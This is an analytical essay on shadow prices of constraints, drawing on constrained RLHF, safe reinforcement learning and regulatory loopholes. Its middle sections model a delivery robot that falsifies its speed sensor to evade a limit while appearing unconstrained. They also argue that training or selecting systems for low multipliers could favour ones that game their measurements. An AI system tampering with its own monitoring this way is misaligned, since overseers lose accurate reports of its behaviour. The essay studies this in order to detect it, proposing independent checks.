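Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, limited the rewards instead of the divergence. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched a human reference in wording, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text metrics stood in for human judgement. When the researchers trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point, where the real shadow price of a limit on that reward would be zero.

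The two rewards interact, so the researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores and used its highest point as the targets, 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent. They then trained models to meet these targets while staying as close as possible to the starting model, learning the multipliers during training. The most successful version required the model to hit the targets exactly. As with the robot ordered to drive at 6, a multiplier could then be negative, which pushed an excessive score back down.

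This version beat ordinary training with fixed weights, and its results held up better when training ran three times as long. It did worse when the targets were set 10 percent higher or lower, or when the proxy points were found for each reward separately. Another version, closer to a conventional safety limit, maximised the combined reward under a ceiling on each component. It did less well, apparently because its training was unstable.

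Moskovitz and colleagues needed the evaluation score, not the multipliers, to locate the proxy points, and they name this dependence as a weakness of the method. They also squashed the multipliers into a fixed range, so the learned values are weights rather than prices per unit of reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It set the limit at that model's proxy point, which was again found by comparing the model's scores with those of a gold model.

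### How large the budget should be

Later work has extended Gao and colleagues' curve and changed the advice on budgets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, so these methods also have a turning point. When GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

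The turning point also varies between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training runs on three sizes of the Pythia language model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimisation at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models. A developer therefore cannot simply copy a budget from a smaller or larger model.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They model responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and prove that no method can gain more true reward than

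σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a budget of about log(pM), more divergence can bring more true reward. Beyond it the bound is flat, although the proxy price is still positive. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. If pM is 1,000, the useful budget is around 7 nats, and doubling it takes a pM of about a million.

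They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, against 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for logarithmic growth is much stronger than the evidence for taking the square root of the logarithm. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and the rule has not yet been tested with reinforcement learning or human judges.

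### Useful systems also gain from looser limits

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a project that trained a model to reason at length without one, on the grounds that a large divergence is acceptable if it improves the reasoning. If that is right, a KL limit on such a model would have a positive multiplier because it held back real improvement. The same paper notes that a KL limit only restricts the damage a bad proxy can do and does not repair the proxy.

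*CLAUSE* (2025) describes a plainer case, a question-answering system with limits on the average number of tokens it uses, the number of steps it takes and the amount of a knowledge graph it consults. A positive price on tokens means that a larger allowance would produce more correct answers, which users want.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) limits a model's average level of sycophantic agreement to no more than its level before reward training. The multiplier is positive exactly when training without the limit would produce a model that exceeds this level. Loosening this limit would probably be bad for users, although its multiplier has the same sign as the one on tokens.

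A positive price alone therefore does not show that a system is misaligned. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the real benefit at more than one limit. If the robot's owner lowers the limit from 3 to 2.5, earnings fall from 21 dollars to 18.75, but the owner's benefit after floor repairs and accidents rises from 3 dollars to 3.75. This test works only if the owner's accounts include the costs that the robot's formula omits. Human ratings of a language model can have the same gap, because raters sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues' experiments could not detect such errors because they treated the gold model's score as the truth.

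## How a way round the limit lowers the price

The delivery robot's limit applies to the speed its sensor reports, which until now has always been the true speed. If the robot can alter the sensor, it can drive faster while its multiplier falls. A low multiplier may then mean that the limit no longer restricts the robot's true speed.

### A sensor that under-reads

Suppose the robot can make its sensor under-read, at a cost of 1.5 dollars a trip for each unit of speed it hides. This is a way round the limit: an action that lowers the measured cost without lowering the real one. The robot now chooses a true speed x and a hidden amount y to maximise

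10x − x² − 1.5y, subject to x − y ≤ 3 and y ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian is 10x − x² − 1.5y − λ(x − y − 3). If the robot hides anything at all, the slope must be zero in both variables:

1. For the true speed, 10 − 2x − λ = 0. The slope of earnings equals the multiplier, as before.
2. For the hidden amount, −1.5 + λ = 0. Hiding one more unit costs 1.5 dollars and frees one unit of the limit, which is worth λ.

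The second equation gives λ = 1.5, down from 4, and the first then gives x = 4.25. The sensor reports 3, so the robot hides 1.25 units at a cost of about 1.88 dollars. It earns 24.44 dollars, for a profit of 22.56, compared with 21 for an honest robot.

The table repeats the calculation for other costs of hiding a unit. The last column shows the owner's real benefit from the previous section, 4x − x², before subtracting the cost of tampering.

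| Cost of hiding one unit | True speed | Reported speed | Robot's profit | Multiplier | Owner's real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 or more | 3 | 3 | $21.00 | 4 | $3.00 |
| $3 | 3.5 | 3 | $21.25 | 3 | $1.75 |
| $1.50 | 4.25 | 3 | $22.56 | 1.5 | −$1.06 |
| $0.50 | 4.75 | 3 | $24.06 | 0.5 | −$3.56 |
| $0 | 5 | 3 | $25.00 | 0 | −$5.00 |

The robot in the bottom row drives exactly as it would with no limit, but an owner who saw only the log and the multiplier would conclude that it was under no pressure. The true speeds and profits are the same as under a fine at the same rate, but an owner who charges a fine has to know the true speed, and this owner doesn't.

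### The price cannot exceed the cost of the way round

Let k(y) be the cost to a system of lowering the measured cost by y without changing the real one. If the system uses this way round and could still use more of it, the optimum requires

λ = k′(y).

When the system uses a way round, the shadow price λ of the measured limit equals the marginal cost of the way round, because the system would gain by hiding slightly more if λ were higher and slightly less if it were lower. If the system doesn't use the way round, λ is at most k′(0), the cost of hiding the first unit.

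When each hidden unit costs the same, tightening the limit doesn't change the real cost. If the owner lowers the limit from 3 to 2, the tampering robot hides 2.25 units instead of 1.25 and still drives at 4.25. Its multiplier stays at 1.5, while an honest robot's would rise from 4 to 6. Tightening works better when each further unit is more expensive to hide. If hiding y units costs y² dollars, a robot under a limit of 3 drives at 4, hides 1 unit and has a multiplier of 2. Under a limit of 2 it drives at 3.5, so its driving falls by half as much as the limit.

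A fixed cost makes the change more abrupt. If the robot must also pay a set-up cost before it can hide anything, it will tamper only if that cost is below 1.56 dollars a trip, the extra profit from tampering. The multiplier is 4 when the set-up cost is above that figure and 1.5 when it is just below. A small improvement in the robot's ability to tamper could therefore make the multiplier fall suddenly, even if the robot's objective favours speed no more or less than before.

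The lower multiplier correctly measures how much the robot would still gain from a higher official limit. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 is worth 3 dollars a trip to the honest robot but only 1.50 to the tampering one, which has less reason to ask for a change because it has already taken part of the gain. The multiplier does not measure how well the limit restrains the robot's speed.

### What carmakers spent on fuel-economy credit

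An outsider can sometimes observe what a firm spends on a way round a limit without knowing the firm's other costs. That spending reveals the limit's shadow price, so economists have used it to measure what regulation costs. *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) applies this method to the American fuel-economy standards, which require a carmaker's new vehicles to reach a minimum average of miles per gallon.

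The rules gave carmakers extra credit for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on petrol or on a blend containing up to 85 percent ethanol. The credit did not depend on which fuel the owner bought. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New Administration Policy Increases Oil Dependence And Global Warming*, carmakers sold more than 800,000 of these vehicles in 2002, but in January 2004 only 182 places in the United States offered the blend.

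Let a be the extra cost of building one vehicle with flexible-fuel capacity, and let b be the number of miles per gallon by which the official average would rise if the whole fleet had it. Converting a further 1 percent of the fleet costs 0.01a per vehicle sold and raises the average by roughly 0.01b. The carmaker can also raise the average honestly, by selling smaller cars or fitting better engines. To maximise profit, it uses both methods until the last bit of improvement costs the same either way, which gives

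λ = a/b.

Here λ is the profit lost per vehicle sold for each mile per gallon added to the standard. *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards and the Market for New Vehicles* (Klier and Linn, 2011) puts the cost of the flexible-fuel equipment at about 100 to 200 dollars per vehicle. If a were 150 dollars and b were 10 (an invented figure), the shadow price would be 15 dollars. Anderson and Sallee estimated it at 9 to 27 dollars per vehicle.

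Klier and Linn list four conditions that the method needs:

- The standard constrains the carmaker, which uses the credits to comply.
- The carmaker has converted some of its vehicles but not all of them.
- The carmaker has not reached the legal ceiling on the credits.
- Buyers place no value on flexible-fuel capacity.

The robot example shows why the loophole must be in use but not exhausted. If the sensor can under-read by at most 0.5 units, the robot hides the full 0.5 and drives at 3.5, where the slope of its earnings is 3. Hiding still costs 1.5 dollars per unit, so an economist who took that cost as the multiplier would get half the true value. If hiding cost 6 dollars per unit, the robot would hide nothing, and the cost would overstate the multiplier of 4. The cost of a loophole is thus a lower bound on the multiplier when the loophole is exhausted and an upper bound when it is unused.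 The last condition matters because if buyers paid extra for the capacity, the credits would cost the carmaker less than the equipment does.

Anderson and Sallee found that the conditions held for the large American carmakers. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, summarises some of their evidence, including that vehicles with the capacity sold for the same price as those without it and that about 75 percent of surveyed owners did not know their vehicle had it. From 1993 to 2006, each of the three large American carmakers would have missed the standard without the credits.

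In the 2009 version of their paper, Anderson and Sallee noted that their estimates were well below the fine of 55 dollars per vehicle for each mile per gallon by which a carmaker missed the standard. Other methods give much higher figures. In *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, Jacobsen (2012) inferred shadow costs of several hundred dollars per car from how carmakers marked up their efficient and inefficient models between 1997 and 2001. He attributed the excess over the fine to the legal, political and reputational damage of breaking the rules.

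Jacobsen attributes part of the difference to fuel prices. Petrol cost 1.45 dollars a gallon in his data, and when he simulated a price of 3.50 dollars, two of the fleets became unconstrained and the shadow costs of the others fell by more than half. His main model also lets carmakers comply only by changing prices. Klier and Linn observe that estimates of the cost of the standards tend to be lower when a study allows for more of the ways a firm can respond. A carmaker with unused credits available at 20 dollars has no reason to spend several hundred on an actual improvement of the same size, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile for the same firm in the same year.

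### What banks paid to hide their risks

*The shadow cost of bank capital requirements* (Kisin and Manela, 2016) applies the same method to banks. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, so that its owners absorb losses before its depositors do. The requirement is a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks moved loans into conduits, separate companies that raised money by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. The banks guaranteed this debt, so they still bore the risk of the loans. But capital rules counted none of the guaranteed amount as bank assets before 2004, and only 10 percent of it afterwards. A bank could therefore report a higher capital ratio without becoming safer.

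The slides that Kisin and Manela presented in 2015 set out the condition for the best use of the loophole. If θ is the share of a bank's assets in conduits, α is the extra cost of funding a dollar of assets that way, and K_θ is the rate at which the reported ratio rises with θ, then

α = λK_θ, so λ = α/K_θ.

For example, a bank with 100 billion dollars of assets, all of which count in full, and a capital ratio of 9 percent has to move about 1.1 billion dollars into conduits to raise its reported ratio by a tenth of a percentage point. If the extra cost is 0.027 percent a year, the bank pays about 300,000 dollars a year, or 3 million per percentage point. λ is then 0.003, which is also the average that Kisin and Manela found for the main ratio.

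They measured α as the after-tax difference between the interest rates on conduit debt and on ordinary short-term debt issued by financial firms. Their data covered 18 American banking groups from late 2002 to mid-2007. These groups held about half of all American bank assets, but conduits held on average between 1 and 3 percent of the groups' assets, so the groups could have used the loophole much more than they did.

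Raising the requirement by one percentage point would have cost the participating banks about 220 million dollars a year in total, or 14 million for the average bank. In an article about the research, Manela puts the average cost at 0.4 percent of a bank's annual profits. The interest-rate difference might miss some of the cost of using conduits, so the researchers also calculated an upper bound of about a billion dollars a year for the whole group.

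The limit may not have been binding. The banks' average ratio was 9 percent, and the regulatory threshold for a well-capitalised bank was 6 percent. In the robot's problem, that much slack would mean a multiplier of zero. But banks face unexpected losses, so they have reason to keep a reserve above the minimum, and a higher minimum may lead them to hold more capital. The 18 groups were also much closer to the threshold than other banks, whose average ratio was 13.3 percent. When Kisin and Manela restricted the sample to banks nearer the threshold, their estimates rose only slightly.

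### A cheap rule or a cheap escape

A low estimate of the shadow price can mean that honest compliance costs little, or that it would be expensive but firms have found a cheap way to avoid it. The shadow price would be the same in both cases, because a firm with a usable loophole complies honestly only up to the point where doing more would cost more than using the loophole.

Jacobsen interprets the carmakers' low figure as a sign that the standard barely restricted them in years when petrol was expensive. He notes that they did not fully use the loophole even though it was so cheap, which could be because they had little need for it or because they were poorly managed. But leaving part of a loophole unused is weak evidence that the limit has little effect. Even if the robot's sensor could under-read by 5 units, the robot would hide only 1.25, because hiding more would lose it more than the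 extra speed would gain. The American carmakers' dependence on the credits from 1993 to 2006 suggests that the standard would have required real changes without them.

This distinction determines what a tighter standard would achieve. If carmakers can add flexible-fuel vehicles at a constant cost, they will meet a slightly higher standard by adding more of them. Leard and McConnell (2015) point out in *New Markets for Pollution and Energy Efficiency* that such a vehicle may emit no less than an ordinary one of the same age. In that case, the rule would cost 9 to 27 dollars per vehicle for each mile per gallon and save almost no fuel. Similarly, lowering the robot's limit to 2 leaves its true speed at 4.25.

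Manela compares the banks' shadow price, the estimated cost of meeting a tighter requirement, with the cost of real capital. Under a standard theory of corporate finance, shareholders' money costs a bank more than debt only because interest payments reduce its taxes. Even this modest extra cost is far higher than the shadow price. Manela concludes that regulators would have to raise the required ratio by 10 percentage points to raise the true ratio by one. The low shadow price would then mainly measure how easily banks could avoid the rule.

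When investors stopped renewing the conduits' debt, most of the losses fell on the banks that had guaranteed it (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013). The shadow price of the capital rule had stayed low throughout, even though the banks had kept the risk that the rule was meant to make them hold capital against.

### How European cars passed their emission tests

The studies of carmakers and banks infer how much compliance was real. Reynaert and Sallee's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2019) measures it directly in the European car market by comparing cars' official ratings with the fuel their drivers bought.

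The European Union announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in 2007 and began to enforce them in 2012. Emissions ratings came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver drove the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. Independent facilities ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them. The rules let carmakers remove optional equipment and side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres. Carmakers could also tune an engine to do well on that series of speeds.

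Reynaert and Sallee used records of 66 million visits to fuel stations by more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. For cars built before 2007, the gap between fuel use on the road and in the laboratory was small and fairly stable. It then grew to an average of more than 50 percent for cars of the 2014 model year. About 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false. Many of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their fuel, which might affect the size of the gap. But this does not easily explain why the gap started to grow when the ratings began to matter for regulation, or why the pattern was similar for all carmakers.

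Gaming also made compliance cheaper. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) found that official emissions fell by 14 percent through both better technology and gaming, and that the policy missed its emission target. In Reynaert's model, stricter enforcement would have forced carmakers to adopt more expensive technology, reducing their profits and raising car prices, but it would also have saved far more carbon dioxide, enough to make the policy worthwhile overall. In the robot example, stricter enforcement means the owner seals the sensor, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 4 and lowers the true speed from 4.25 to 3.

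In 2017 the European Union introduced a more realistic emissions test. Petrol cars now emit 23.7 percent more on the road than in the test, and diesel cars 18.1 percent more, according to European Commission data in CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. That gap is half what it was under the old test.

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap, because their official ratings assume that drivers use electricity more than they do. *Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions?* (2026) studied 457,303 of them and found average emissions of 138 grams per kilometre on the road and 46 in the test. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated that road emissions were 4.9 times the test figure in 2023, up from 3.5 times in 2021, as newmobility.news (2025) reported. Carmakers can benefit from this gap without tampering with a test. As with flexible-fuel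 vehicles, they earn credit for fuel that drivers could avoid burning but often burn. A better test closed much of one gap while another widened, a pattern similar to the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Choosing systems by their multipliers

A multiplier can be low because the system's objective gives little weight to crossing the limit, or because the system has an easy way round the limit. Training systems to have low multipliers, or training many systems and keeping the one with the lowest, could therefore favour systems that get round the limit.

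Suppose the developer has two robots, both with a reported speed of 3 and a multiplier of zero. One is the priced robot, whose objective already includes a charge of 4 dollars per unit of speed. Its actual speed is also 3, and it earns 21 dollars a trip. The other has the original objective and can alter its sensor at no cost, so it drives at 5 and earns 25 dollars a trip. The developer can't tell the robots apart by their multipliers, and choosing by earnings would favor the one that alters its sensor.

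Training could have the same effect gradually. Once a robot tampers with its sensor, its multiplier equals the cost of hiding one unit of speed, so any change that makes tampering cheaper improves its score. Reducing that cost from 1.5 dollars to 0.5 lowers the multiplier by 1 and raises the true speed by half a unit. If the cost stayed at 1.5 dollars, making the objective less favourable to speed would slow the robot but leave its multiplier at 1.5, unless the change were large enough to stop the tampering.

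The European ratings show how selection can make a measure unreliable. The laboratory test had informed buyers for about a decade before carbon rules depended on it, and the gap between test and road results grew only afterwards. This evidence concerns a measured cost rather than a multiplier, but the incentive is the same. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the regulation also roughly tripled the profit a single carmaker could gain by gaming the test while its competitors stayed honest.

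A developer also can't count on users to complain. Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers usually benefited from the gaming on balance, even when it fooled them, because it kept prices down. People who received the robot's parcels would likewise benefit from faster deliveries, and those it endangered might have no contact with the developer.

### A second measurement

An independent measurement of the limited quantity, here speed, is needed to tell a system under little pressure from one that has evaded its limit, because both can have the same multiplier. Suppose a robot on a quieter site earns 7.5x − x² dollars at speed x and cannot alter its sensor. Under a limit of 3, its true speed is 3 and its multiplier is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, the same as the tampering robot's.

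| Measurement | Calm robot | Tampering robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reported speed | 3 | 3 |
| Multiplier | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True speed, by radar | 3 | 4.25 |
| Multiplier after the owner seals the sensor | 1.5 | 4 |
| True speed if the owner instead lowers the limit to 2 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Multiplier if the owner instead lowers the limit to 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

One reading from a roadside radar shows whether the robot is cheating. Without a radar, the owner can seal the sensor and see whether the multiplier rises, but this works only if the owner has guessed how the robot cheats. The owner can also lower the limit and see whether the multiplier changes, which requires no such guess. A multiplier that stays the same under a tighter limit suggests cheating but doesn't prove it, because a robot that obeyed the limit would also have a constant multiplier if its earnings rose in a straight line with speed.

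The check must not depend on the measurement that the system can alter, and European regulators now have such a check. According to the European Commission, new cars registered since 2021 must carry a device that records their actual fuel consumption, and national authorities must also test cars already in use. These records reveal the plug-in hybrids' excess emissions whether the cause is a modified test car, an unrealistic test or a driver who never charges the battery.

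Occasional checks can be enough if the system's objective counts the penalty for being caught. Suppose the owner's radar checks a random fraction q of the robot's trips, and the owner charges F dollars for each hidden unit it finds. Hiding a unit then costs the robot 1.5 + qF dollars on average. The robot stops tampering when this cost reaches 4 dollars, so qF must be at least 2.5. If the radar checks one trip in ten, the charge must be at least 25 dollars per hidden unit. With a charge of 10 dollars, hiding a unit costs 2.5 dollars on average, and the robot drives at 3.75 with a multiplier of 2.5.

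The multiplier therefore rises as the checks improve, and an owner trying to keep it low would wrongly take this as a reason to stop checking. The radar can also stop being useful if the robot learns where the radar is and slows down only there. A developer who uses one set of checks in training should keep a second set out of both training and selection, and compare the results from the two sets.

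## Reading the price from a training run

Developers who train an agent by trial and error have no formula for its multiplier, but many of their training programs adjust a multiplier and log its value, λ, at every update. Developers can read the shadow price of a safety limit from this log only once training has settled. One common setting also pushes the logged value towards 1, however much pressure the limit is under.

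### Training under a limit

The usual model for a learning agent with a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states
- a set of actions
- a probability for each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward and a cost for each step
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less
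- a limit d on the total cost

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return and its cost are the expected discounted sums

J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ],

and the agent's task is to maximise J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) at or below d. V(d) is the highest return that any permitted policy achieves. Such problems normally have no duality gap, so some fee on cost matches the limit.

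The standard method looks for that fee by alternating two steps. It first adjusts the policy to raise J_R − λJ_C, treating λ as fixed. It then adjusts λ by dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it.

### A running sum of violations

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write out the sum that this rule accumulates. Unless λ hits zero on the way, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. With η = 0.035, a limit of 25 and a cost that stays at 50, each update adds 0.875, and ten updates add 8.75. The increase is the same whether the reward favours the extra cost strongly or only slightly. An agent that is slow to learn can therefore build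 up as high a multiplier as one under great pressure.

The multiplier λ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is no higher than the limit. If the policy is also the best response to λ at that point, all the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions hold and λ is the shadow price.

Before that point, λ can be far too high or far too low. Suppose the delivery robot starts at a speed of 5 under a limit of 3. At each update, the robot changes its speed by a tenth of the slope, 10 − 2x − λ, and the training program changes λ by half the excess speed.

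| Update | Speed | Logged λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4.48 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 6.11 |
| 15 | 2.37 | 5.05 |
| 24 | 3.02 | 3.34 |
| At rest | 3.00 | 4.00 |

At update 4 the multiplier nearly equals the shadow price, but only by coincidence, since the robot is still far above its speed limit. The multiplier keeps rising while the speed exceeds the limit of 3, so it peaks just as the speed falls back to 3. By then it is 50% above the shadow price, and the robot slows down much more than it needs to. At update 24 the robot is almost exactly at its limit, but the multiplier is below the shadow price.

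*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. Proofs that dual ascent converges usually require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. Slower changes reduce the swings but lengthen the time before the logged multiplier is informative. Averaging λ over several whole cycles usually gives a better estimate of the shadow price than taking the last value in the log.

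### A limit that no policy can meet

Suppose the limit is 25 but no policy can bring the cost below 30. With η = 0.035, the multiplier then rises by at least 0.175 at every update, so after 1,000 updates it is at least 175. Because no policy satisfies the limit, V(25) does not exist and the multiplier is not a shadow price.

Some methods keep the multiplier within a fixed range. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, for example, proves that under its assumptions the best multiplier lies in a bounded interval, and clips any update that would leave it. A multiplier that stays at the top of its range is ambiguous in the same way as the price of a Texas line at its cap, but the limit may also be unattainable. A developer can check this by training an agent only to minimize the cost. If that agent's cost stays above 25, this network and training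 method cannot meet the limit, though a better agent might.

### Damping the swings

Engineers would recognise dual ascent as integral control, which corrects a machine according to its accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard industrial controller:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Here I is the running sum of excesses, which cannot fall below zero, and D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term, K_P(J_C − d), raises the multiplier as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the agent is back under the limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 2 to the delivery robot's program lowers the multiplier's peak from 6.11 to 4.40.

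In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, a large K_I also removed the oscillations, but the agent earned lower returns because the multiplier λ swung between extremes. Adding a proportional term kept the cost steady and the returns high. When the cost settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms vanish, so λ settles at the same value as it would without them. During training, though, a spike in λ may reflect a single noisy batch of experience.

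Sometimes the multiplier can't be read without the proportional term. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, where sin x may not exceed some level. If that level is 0.6, the multiplier at the optimum is 0.75. But if the multiplier is fixed at 0.75, the optimiser goes to π/2, where sin x is 1, and no other fixed value makes it stop at the limit. A controller with a strong enough proportional term does settle at the limit, and its multiplier is then the correct local shadow price, even though the optimiser would leave the limit if the developer froze the multiplier at that value.

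Methods published in 2026 extend this approach and affect the logged multiplier in different ways. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbances that push the cost around, and report up to 74 percent fewer violations. They also replace the limit early in training with a temporary target that moves smoothly from the agent's initial cost to d, so early multipliers reflect that target rather than d. *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a damping term that leaves the final solution unchanged. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the running sum and solves for a new multiplier from each batch of experience. Old violations no longer accumulate in the multiplier, but the method adds a regularising term to the problem it solves, which can shift the multiplier away from the shadow price.

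Damping is harder when an agent has several limits. *LOCU* (2026) reports that in one such task, only a narrow range of controller settings kept the costs reasonably stable near their limits.

### Prices from eight benchmark tasks

Instead of using the log, a developer can train agents at several limits and compare their returns. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues did this on eight simulated tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). In four tasks a small robot moves around a plane and avoids hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot must stay within a speed limit.

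For each task, the study trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. It also trained agents at two cost limits with each of three methods: a fixed multiplier chosen for the limit, dual ascent, and a controller with proportional and integral terms. It used ten random seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 training runs across all tasks.

The fixed multipliers give a return-cost frontier, the curve of the best return at each level of cost. The slope of this curve is the shadow price. In the Circle task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and almost flat beyond it. In the Button task, the slope hardly changes. In the Hopper task, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again.

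The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier, because a developer who picked at random between a policy from the low-cost end of the flat stretch and one from the far end of the curve would get an average return above the flat stretch. Either training missed better policies in the middle or smoothing distorted the curve.

The paper's results table also gives a rough price for each task, the secant price, which is the difference in return between two limits divided by the difference in cost. For a concave frontier, it lies between the shadow prices at the two ends. The figures below are for agents trained by dual ascent, with limits of 10 and 25 in the first four tasks and 25 and 400 in the others. Standard deviations across seeds are in brackets.

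| Task | Return at lower limit | Return at higher limit | Costs reached | Secant price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 6.62 (3.12) | 22.83 (1.85) | 9.1 and 25.5 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Button | 0.47 (0.61) | 5.59 (0.93) | 7.8 and 26.7 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Push | 0.59 (0.41) | 4.38 (2.05) | 8.9 and 25.4 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Circle | 42.43 (5.25) | 41.80 (10.25) | 9.6 and 19.9 | −0.06 | 0.35 |
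| Hopper | 1,683 (38) | 1,683 (141) | 24.5 and 357.8 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Walker2d | 3,128 (77) | 3,400 (418) | 22.6 and 381.7 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,746 (541) | 2,940 (534) | 22.3 and 315.4 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 3,387 (23) | 2,727 (1,055) | 27.8 and 323.5 | −2.23 | 1.13 |

The standard errors include only the spread in returns. In the Goal task, each extra unit of permitted cost raises reward by about one unit, and the estimate is fairly precise. The price is about 0.27 in Button and close to zero in Hopper. The negative estimate in Ant can't be the true price, because an agent with a looser limit could always keep its old policy. The estimate is negative because training at the higher limit often failed to find a policy as good as the one found at the lower limit.

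A developer who trained only one agent at each limit would get errors about three times as large. In Walker2d, the error would be about 1.2 on a price of 0.76, too large to establish even that the price is positive.

The training method also affects the estimated price. With fixed multipliers, the Hopper agents earned a reward of 1,292 at a cost of 6 and 1,980 at a cost of 429, which gives a price of about 1.6 instead of zero. Some of the difference arises because the fixed-multiplier range includes costs below 25, where reward rises steeply with cost. Results also vary widely between seeds.

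At the end of training, the Goal agents' cost was still 27.5, above their limit of 10. The controller's integral setting was 0.0001, so even this large excess added less than 0.002 to the running term at each update. The last multiplier in such a log is a value the controller was still adjusting.

### Units and comparisons between tasks

The price depends on how the reward and cost are scaled, so a price of 1.0 in Goal and 0.27 in Button does not show that the limit in Goal is under more pressure. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes its multiplier 10 times as large. Stooke and colleagues tested this in the Goal task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The multipliers changed roughly in proportion to the rewards, although the largest was still rising when training ended. Multiplying the cost and its limit by 10 divides the multiplier by 10, just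 as writing the speed limit as 2x ≤ 6 halved the delivery robot's multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues argue for this reason that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own and rarely transfers between tasks, whereas a limit is in the same units as the cost it restricts.

Several ratios remove the units. The table shows them for the delivery robot at a limit of 3. In the last column, the robot also receives a fixed 75 dollars for each trip, which doesn't affect its choice of speed.

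| Measure | Earnings in dollars | Earnings in cents | Fixed $75 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier λ | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| Share of attainable value lost, (V(∞) − V(d)) / V(∞) | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Elasticity, λd / V(d) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Ratio of the multipliers at limits 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the range lost, (V(∞) − V(d)) / (V(∞) − V(0)) | 16% | 16% | 16% |

V(∞) is the best value without a limit. Elasticity is the percentage gain in value from loosening the limit by 1 percent. Both elasticity and the simple share of value lost depend on the zero point of the reward scale, which is often arbitrary. In the Button task, a price of 0.27 gives an elasticity of about 4.5 at the lower limit and 1.3 at the higher one. If every episode earned 100 extra points, the elasticities would be 0.02 and 0.07, and the higher limit would appear to be under more pressure.

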